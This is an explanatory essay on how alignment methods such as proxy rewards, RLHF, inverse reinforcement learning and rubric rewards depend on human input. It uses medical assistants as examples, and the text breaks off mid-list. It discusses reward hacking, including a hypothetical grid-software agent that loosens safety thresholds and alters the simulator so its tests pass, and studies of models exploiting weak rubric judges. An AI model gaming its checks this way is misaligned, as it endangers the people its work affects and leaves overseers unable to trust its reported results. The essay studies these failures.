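# How AI alignment depends on hand-designed objectives, expert supervision and fallible human judgement

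## How human input shapes what an AI system learns

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act as people intend. Modern systems learn their behaviour from text, examples and scores instead of having developers write it line by line. Somewhere in the learning process, a person has to decide what counts as a good result. Alignment methods differ in what kind of human input they use, how much they need, and who can provide it.

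Medical assistants, programs that answer patients' questions about their health, are a useful example because developers have tried almost every kind of human input on them. A medical assistant starts as a language model, trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. That text includes far more medical research than any one clinician has read. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) points out that it also includes outdated and debunked research and a good deal of uninformed social media. Nobody should therefore expect the model to give sound advice by default. Developers have to train it further to draw on the sound medicine it has learned, and they need some way to mark which answers do.

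### Reward and proxy objectives

In reinforcement learning, the system tries an answer and receives a number for it, called the reward. A training algorithm then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A system's policy is its rule for choosing its behaviour. For the medical assistant, the policy gives a probability for every answer the assistant might give to a question. Optimisation means repeatedly adjusting the policy towards higher reward.

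The developers want patients to end up healthier and better informed. They cannot observe that for every practice answer, so they reward something they can observe, such as a match with a textbook or a reader's rating. This substitute for what people want, which the system is trained on, is called a proxy objective. A measurable quantity that a person chooses for that objective, such as the number of warnings in an answer, is called a handcrafted feature.

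Proxies can fail by leaving things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the world gives no weight to the others. Theorists later proved a version of this for omitted attributes. Similarly, a medical assistant rewarded only for correct diagnoses loses no reward if it terrifies the patient.

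A proxy can also fail even if it tracked the goal well when the developers chose it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In Amodei and colleagues' illustration, an office cleaner's success normally rises with the amount of bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Length can be a similarly unreliable proxy for the quality of medical answers. Thorough answers tend to be long, but automated graders can favour long answers whether or not they are thorough. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI, therefore reports a length-adjusted score for one of its components, a set of 525 queries from clinicians.

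### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write a formula for it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. Earlier researchers had assumed that the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dropped the features and asked people to choose the better of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for that movement by hand.

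For language models, the method became a three-step procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first step, demonstration, people write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 in that project), and the model learns to imitate them.

Next come comparisons. The model produces between four and nine answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. From these the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a person would find an answer. It gives each answer a single number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects those numbers to human choices:

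$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks about taking ibuprofen. Answer A warns of bleeding and refers the patient to a pharmacist, while answer B says that a small dose is fine. If the reward model gives A a 2 and B a 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 would raise the predicted rate to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

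Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If they pick B, the training algorithm makes a larger correction, which narrows or reverses the gap between the two rewards.

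In the last step the reward model takes over from the people. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score higher. InstructGPT went through this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Since the reward model is itself a proxy, Goodhart's law applies to it, and Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from demonstrations:

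$$\text{score} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the new policy and the starting policy are to give answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, for instance, an answer that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.46 points of reward. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

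The people who judge an AI system's outputs make both random and systematic errors. Random errors average out over many judgements, but systematic errors lean the same way each time, so collecting more judgements only entrenches them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%. That kind of allowance doesn't help if most readers prefer a confident answer to a correct one, because the reward model will accurately learn that preference and reward confidence.

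What a system learns also depends on which people supply the input. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and comparisons for InstructGPT, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the group they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of an unfamiliar group with 69.6%, so the preferences carried over to other contractors fairly well. But Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. They had screened the labellers for sensitivity to different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. A person could pass that screening without specialist knowledge, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner.

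### Answer keys, rubrics and approval after release

When a question has one right answer, developers don't need a reward model. A program can check the system's answer against an expert's answer key and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This works well for mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice medical exams, but poorly for responding to a frightened patient who describes chest pain, because there is no single right reply.

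*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria of success, and competent people may disagree on them. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, because training on approval then favours the errors that reviewers fail to notice. People can judge other fuzzy tasks well. For example, hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people are good at judging such pictures.

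Medical work mixes results a program can check with results somebody has to judge, often within one case. PhysicianBench, another of the tests in *InclusionMed*, tests AI agents on work with electronic health records and scores them at 670 checkpoints. A program can verify whether the record ended up in the right state, but somebody has to score the reasoning and documentation against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

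Rubrics let developers turn expert opinion on a fuzzy task into a reward. One heavily weighted criterion might be "advises the patient to seek emergency care". A judge, now usually an AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Writing rubrics takes a lot of experts' time. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* is a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases.

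Human input can continue after the assistant goes into use. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of g-AMIE, a Google research system, with actors playing patients. The AI takes the patient's history but withholds any personal medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician reads and edits them, then either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

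Utah is trying a version of this on real patients. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and after that they review monthly. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review. The agreement rate also measures only whether physicians approved of the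 AI's recommendations, so it doesn't show who was right about the other 9%, or whether both missed something in the 91%.

### Three dependencies, and how one replaces another

These methods depend on human input in three ways. Some use handcrafted features, so a person must choose the right things to measure. Others need expert supervision, meaning labels, answers, criteria or reviews from specialists, who are few and expensive. And many rely on people without special training to judge reliably which of two outputs is better.

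Developers who remove hand-designed objectives, expert supervision or human judgement usually end up relying more on another of the three. Christiano and colleagues replaced handcrafted features with the judgement of contractors, who took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. That is long enough to judge a backflip, but judging answers about drug interactions requires a pharmacist or a physician, so the method then depends on experts. Rubrics save experts time, since a physician writes the criteria once and an AI judge applies them thousands of times. But the model earns no reward for anything the physician left out, which is also the weakness of handcrafted features.

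An AI model can write the rubrics too, and here there are numbers for what the experts contribute. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of the training:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives an overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
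| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last came without any reference answers, so the checklist format alone accounts for much of it. The last four points came from the reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. The AI wrote the checklists, but it still needed somebody to have answered the questions properly. Physicians also wrote the criteria by which HealthBench marked all four models, so even the evidence that the method in the second row works depends on experts.

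### Two problems called scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the usual name for research that tries to reduce these dependencies, and it has two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues' definition covers cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but cannot do so often. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is how happy a user would be with its work after spending a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from a few careful evaluations and many quick ones, such as a check for visible dirt.

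Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. They use medical advice as an illustration, asking whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they evaluate the result. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a system that knew more medicine than any physician, except that clinicians can still check the result of the experiment.

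Having too few experts to supervise an AI system is a different problem from having none who can judge its answers. More money and more physicians ease the shortage, but they do not help once no physician can tell a good answer from a bad one. A method that spreads scarce expertise thinly may fail outright when the expertise does not exist. The capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and its supervisor, matters only when experts cannot judge the answers. This gap is no longer hypothetical in medicine. Across 60 simulated cases, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than early-career physicians under the same restrictions. The physicians supervising it had at least five years' experience. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their set-up did not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimated the clinicians.

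Whether human reviewers first face too much AI output or output they can't understand depends on the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that in AI research the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. Utah's schedule also suggests that volume can be the earlier problem, because physicians check less as the number of patients grows, even though they can easily judge a blood-pressure prescription renewal.

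## Hand-chosen reward features and models of human behaviour

Before reviewers can run short of time or understanding, somebody has to give an AI system an objective. Designers of robots and other automated systems long wrote it by hand, often as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(\xi)$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning everything the system does from start to finish. Each φ measures one feature of the trajectory, and each w is that feature's weight. In an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot 1 point for reaching its target, 0.1 for each square of dirt path and −0.2 for each square of grass. A route to the target over four squares of dirt and one of grass therefore earns 1.2 points. A rubric for medical answers has the same form, with its criteria as the features.

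The weights determine how much grass the robot should cross for a better route, but only features on the list can affect its choice. Researchers found ways to learn the weights from people well before they could do without the list.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour of someone who is good at a task, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose an experienced driver always takes a long dirt track around a lawn. A reward with a negative weight on grass would explain this if the weight were large enough to make the detour worthwhile. But demonstrations alone don't settle the weights. Doubling all of them would explain the driver's route equally well, and so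 would setting them all to zero, since every route would then be equally good.

A system can often perform well without the exact weights. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward, yet it performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that reward. This is possible because the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot's routes contain on average as much dirt and as much grass as the driver's, the robot earns the same reward whatever the weights are.

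That reasoning only works if the list of features includes everything the driver cares about. Perhaps the driver also avoids birds' nests on the ground. If nests aren't listed as a feature, the algorithm can't learn this, and a robot that drives on dirt and grass exactly as much as the driver does may still run over the nests.

### What happens to the attributes an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete list of reward features can do. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a state s gives each attribute a value. True utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the system has used up the resources, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute i has a minimum value,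 bᵢ. The designer supplies a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J < L of them. The system then maximises the proxy.

Under their Theorem 1, if this optimisation settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. If an unnamed attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a named attribute and score higher on the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

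A final state of this kind may still be acceptable if the floors are high. Theorem 2 gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. Take any level of utility u and consider the states that are both affordable and at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

This set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u if and only if the following holds. For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that names fewer than L attributes, and every unnamed attribute k, there is a level B such that, if the floor of k lies below B, full optimisation of the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower. (If the optimisation never settles, utility keeps dipping to u or lower.)

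Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or unacceptable. One state then has the highest proxy score among acceptable states. If the minimum value of k is low enough, the system can start from that state and reduce k a little further to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, giving a higher proxy score than any acceptable state. A system that maximises the proxy therefore ends up in an unacceptable state.

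The condition excludes worlds in which attributes trade against each other at a constant rate indefinitely. If utility and resource use are both sums of the attributes, lowering one attribute by a unit frees enough resources to raise another by exactly one unit, so a system that wastes nothing can keep shifting resources without lowering total utility. Unlimited losses typically arise because diminishing returns or rising resource requirements turn a trade that was worthwhile at first into a bad one. The theorem also does not imply disaster where the attributes' minimum values are high, or where something stops the system before it has finished optimising.

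Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of the values' squares at 100 or less. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible course. Its starting point and minimum values of zero are illustrative, though starting with high diversity and well-being fits the paper's assumption that the service begins with a chronological or random feed.

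| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains used up | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, so designers who checked the early results would have good reason to trust the proxy. After the second row, the two diverge. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 1% while lowering true utility by about 12%.

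The size of the loss depends on the starting point and the floors. The same optimisation would raise the true utility of a feed that started with only revenue, at (10, 0, 0, 0), from 10 to 14.1. The floors of zero also keep the final loss modest, and the unlimited losses of Theorem 2 need attributes that can fall much further. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes in their example and found that optimising any of them eventually lowered true utility, so the pattern does not come from an unlucky choice of proxy.

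### Assumptions about how people choose

Inverse reinforcement learning has a second hand-chosen ingredient. Behaviour is evidence of preferences only under some assumption about how people turn preferences into actions. The simplest assumption is perfect rationality, under which people always take the best action open to them. A more forgiving one is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

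$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. With two options and a β of 1, this model of choice becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF, so the reward models behind language models make the same assumption about how people choose.

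Reward inference can go wrong even when people choose sensibly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

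The researchers then simulated people choosing routes on a grid that contained lava. One simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those crossed lava. The robot wrongly assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but never reached the goal. It therefore inferred badly wrong weights and chose worse routes. In the team's randomised tests, wrong assumptions about people's options did no harm in the median case. In the worst cases, however, the inferred preference moved strongly towards the opposite of the true one.

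Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to separate people's preferences from their irrationality. A patient who keeps skipping blood-pressure tablets may want to stay healthy but be forgetful, or may mind the side effects more than the risk of a stroke and be choosing sensibly. An absurd explanation also fits: the patient wants the opposite of what someone sensibly skipping the tablets would want, and always picks the worst option for themselves. It fits because reversing both the reward and the person's tendency to seek it leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

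Watching the patient for longer cannot rule out explanations that predict the same behaviour. Theorems summarised in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) show that degenerate solutions always remain even when the learning algorithm favours the simplest joint account of preferences and behaviour. Some assumption about people therefore has to come from outside the data. Asking the patient helps only to the extent that one can assume something about how accurately people report what they want.

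### How accurate a model of people has to be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), derived which departures from the standard models are harmless, assuming unlimited data. The looser of its two standards requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The analysis included a third common model, maximum causal entropy, in which people seek reward while keeping their actions as random as they can.

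| Assumed model of people | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking is out of reach even if the model is correct |
| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

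A model of noisy rationality can still identify the best policy when people make random mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most common one. If pharmacists choose the wrong drug in 40% of cases, for example, the right drug is still the most common choice. Systematic errors can make a worse action the most common. If most shoppers pick the worse peanuts because of the packaging, the model is no longer guaranteed to identify the best policy, however many shoppers the system observes.

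None of the three models can guarantee that the system will identify the best policies if it assumes the wrong discount rate, the rate at which people value later rewards less than immediate ones. Suppose a patient can have relief worth 10 now or better health worth 15 in a year. At a sensible discount of 10% a year, the later benefit is worth 13.5 today, so the patient should wait. But this patient halves the value of a benefit that is a year away, and takes the relief. A system that assumes a 10% discount must infer that the patient values the later health at no more than 11.1, and it will recommend the same short-sighted choice in future. The guarantee also fails if the system is mistaken about how actions lead to outcomes.

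These results concern exact agreement between the learned and the true best policies, and Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct assumptions would give similar policies. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how the size of the error in a model of human behaviour relates to the size of the error in the inferred reward. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, then for any model and any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but leads the system to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the modelled behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real people's biases are unlikely to follow that pattern.

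Their second theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. In their illustration, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. The technical form of the assumption is strong log-concavity, with a constant c that measures how strongly it holds. The average error is then limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

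θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D measures how far the assumed behaviour differs from the real behaviour, averaged over the situations people reach. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so it is worth improving models of people. The smoothness assumption fails in at least one simple navigation problem.

Hong and colleagues' limit on D for a wrong discount factor is less reassuring when people plan far ahead. The limit contains the difference between the assumed and real factors, divided by (1 − assumed factor) × (1 − real factor). For factors of 0.50 and 0.49, that division multiplies the difference by about 4. For 0.99 and 0.98, which describe much longer planning horizons, it multiplies the same difference by 5,000. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

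The experiments were more encouraging than the worst case. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control over events, then collected demonstrations from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and no small modelling error produced a terrible result. However, the test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also assumed that the data would identify the true reward if the model of people were right. Their results support work on better models but don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose problem arises when the same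 data has to identify both the reward and the model of people.

### Remedies and what they assume about people

Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants instead of as a definition of it. Suppose Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet only dirt, grass and its target. After release the robot meets lava. Her reward contains no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. The proposed method makes the robot calculate which true rewards w* could have led Alice to write the proxy w̃:

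$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is the true reward a robot would earn on average by following Alice's proxy in the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava explains her choice of proxy as well as one that ignores it. The robot samples many candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

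"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on maps where lava covered 5% of the squares. The method avoided lava when the robot had a lava feature without a trustworthy weight, and also when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava feature. Both the method and a robot that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to mislabel at least one lava square as a target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design did worse because the reward was no longer a weighted sum of the sensor readings after the sorting, so the method had to find a weighted sum that fitted the intended behaviour as well as work out how uncertain that sum was.

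The formula for Alice again assumes noisy rationality, this time in how she writes rewards. It assumes that she does well on the cases she considered, that the robot knows which cases those were, and that her mistakes are not biased in one direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with human designers to later work. Their cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they expected that it would eventually need to ask the designer questions.

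A designer can also change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this offers no guarantee if the system can waste resources, since it could ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before anyone reacts. If the system wastes nothing, the designer can raise true utility for a while by naming the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute with value 1 has a sensitivity of 0.5, and one with value 7 has a sensitivity of about 0.07, so the designer should start by naming revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop.

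The designer has to keep track of diversity and well-being to know when to stop, but well-being was missing from the proxy because it is hard to measure. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their attempts to correct it. The model also depends on people correctly judging what they care about most at each moment.

Limiting a system's impact removes the need for constant correction. If the system holds every attribute the proxy omits at its present value, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This restriction is safe, but it can also make the system useless. In the example, there are no spare resources at (1, 1, 7, 7), so a system that may not change diversity or well-being cannot improve anything.

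Combining the two remedies works much better in theory. At each step, the designer names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. In the example, trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), and trading well-being for engagement then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. But the designer needs to know the sensitivity of all four attributes, and the system has to hold constant things that perhaps nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each requirement is hard to meet in practice.

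RLHF replaces the hand-written sum with a reward model that learns its features from data. This seems the most direct way to avoid choosing features by hand, but people still decide which examples the system learns from. In the raw-sensor version of the lava test, the researchers fitted the reward to 1,000 sampled examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Lava was missing from the sample, as it would have been from a written list, so the fitted reward gave it an arbitrary value. Inverse reward design kept the robot safe, not the learned reward. A reward model trained on comparisons also still relies on the assumption of noisy rationality.

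Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the difficulty extends to any fixed objective that scores outcomes, whether people write it or a model learns it. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch each loophole after finding it but cannot list them all in advance.

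Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

V† is the lowest acceptable level of performance, and q is a level slightly above what a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The second factor measures the distance between the two and grows as q approaches zero. The quantity p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If p is one in a million, the objective has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

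Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The theorem does not imply such large numbers. With V† at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. The alarming conclusion therefore holds only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's, although the researchers extend it to clusters of similar outcomes.

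Marklund and colleagues also prove that modest information can be enough for a weaker system. Under mild conditions, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimisation lets the system do better than one that has learned nothing about its surroundings. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising drift from a starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it. In the recommender example, optimisation should stop when the proxy reaches 10, but nothing in the proxy's steady rise from 2 to 14.1 marks that point.

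## Written rules and scoring rubrics used as rewards

With a learned reward model, developers don't have to list features, but nobody can tell what the model rewards by inspecting it. Developers of language models have therefore gone back to writing criteria by hand, now as ordinary sentences that an AI judge applies.

### From general principles to a rubric for every question

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a short list of written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model wrote an answer, criticised it against a principle and rewrote it, and the developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI model used a principle to compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its choices, much as InstructGPT's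 reward model had learned from contractors' choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards back to this method, whose fixed principles applied to every task.

Rule-based rewards, a method OpenAI published in 2024, made the rules narrower. Developers broke a safety policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the refusal contains a brief apology" or "the refusal lectures the user". An AI model judged which statements were true, and a weighted sum of its judgements adjusted the reward model's score. The statements are handcrafted features, but developers don't have to program a way to measure each one.

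A rubric goes further and gives each question its own criteria. Written as a formula, the weighted share of criteria met is:

$$R = \frac{w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_m g_m}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}$$

Each g is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics also list things to avoid, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula, an answer gets credit for each one it avoids.

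Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to telling him to call an ambulance now and a weight of 1 to each of nine minor points, such as asking about his medication or explaining what angina is. An answer with the ambulance advice and three minor points scores 8/14, or 0.57. An answer with all nine minor points but not the ambulance advice scores 9/14, or 0.64, so training makes the dangerous answer more likely.

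The minor points are also easier to learn. A language model can already produce reminders about rest and fluids, but recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone.

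### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

A rubric reward can mislead because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric itself asks for the wrong things. To separate these two problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with AI-written rubrics. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards for one run, and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied them for another. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. In a preliminary test, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

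To track undeserved credit, the researchers looked every 25 training steps at the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If answers gain credit for criteria worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 130 of those points, the rate is 65%.

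| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger model did not help. The medical rate under the weak judge rose by about 25 percentage points in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it had in the one with 7 billion.

The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because a model runs out of real improvements and mostly the judge's mistakes are left to gain from. But answers did get worse under the weak judge. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%. The lower exploitation rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong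 judge matched human experts' pass-or-fail marks about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may reflect disagreement between equally good judges.

An AI model sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge settled for some of them. It might accept "stop taking ibuprofen" when the criterion also required the patient to call a doctor.
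- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had left unsaid, such as a reason for its advice.
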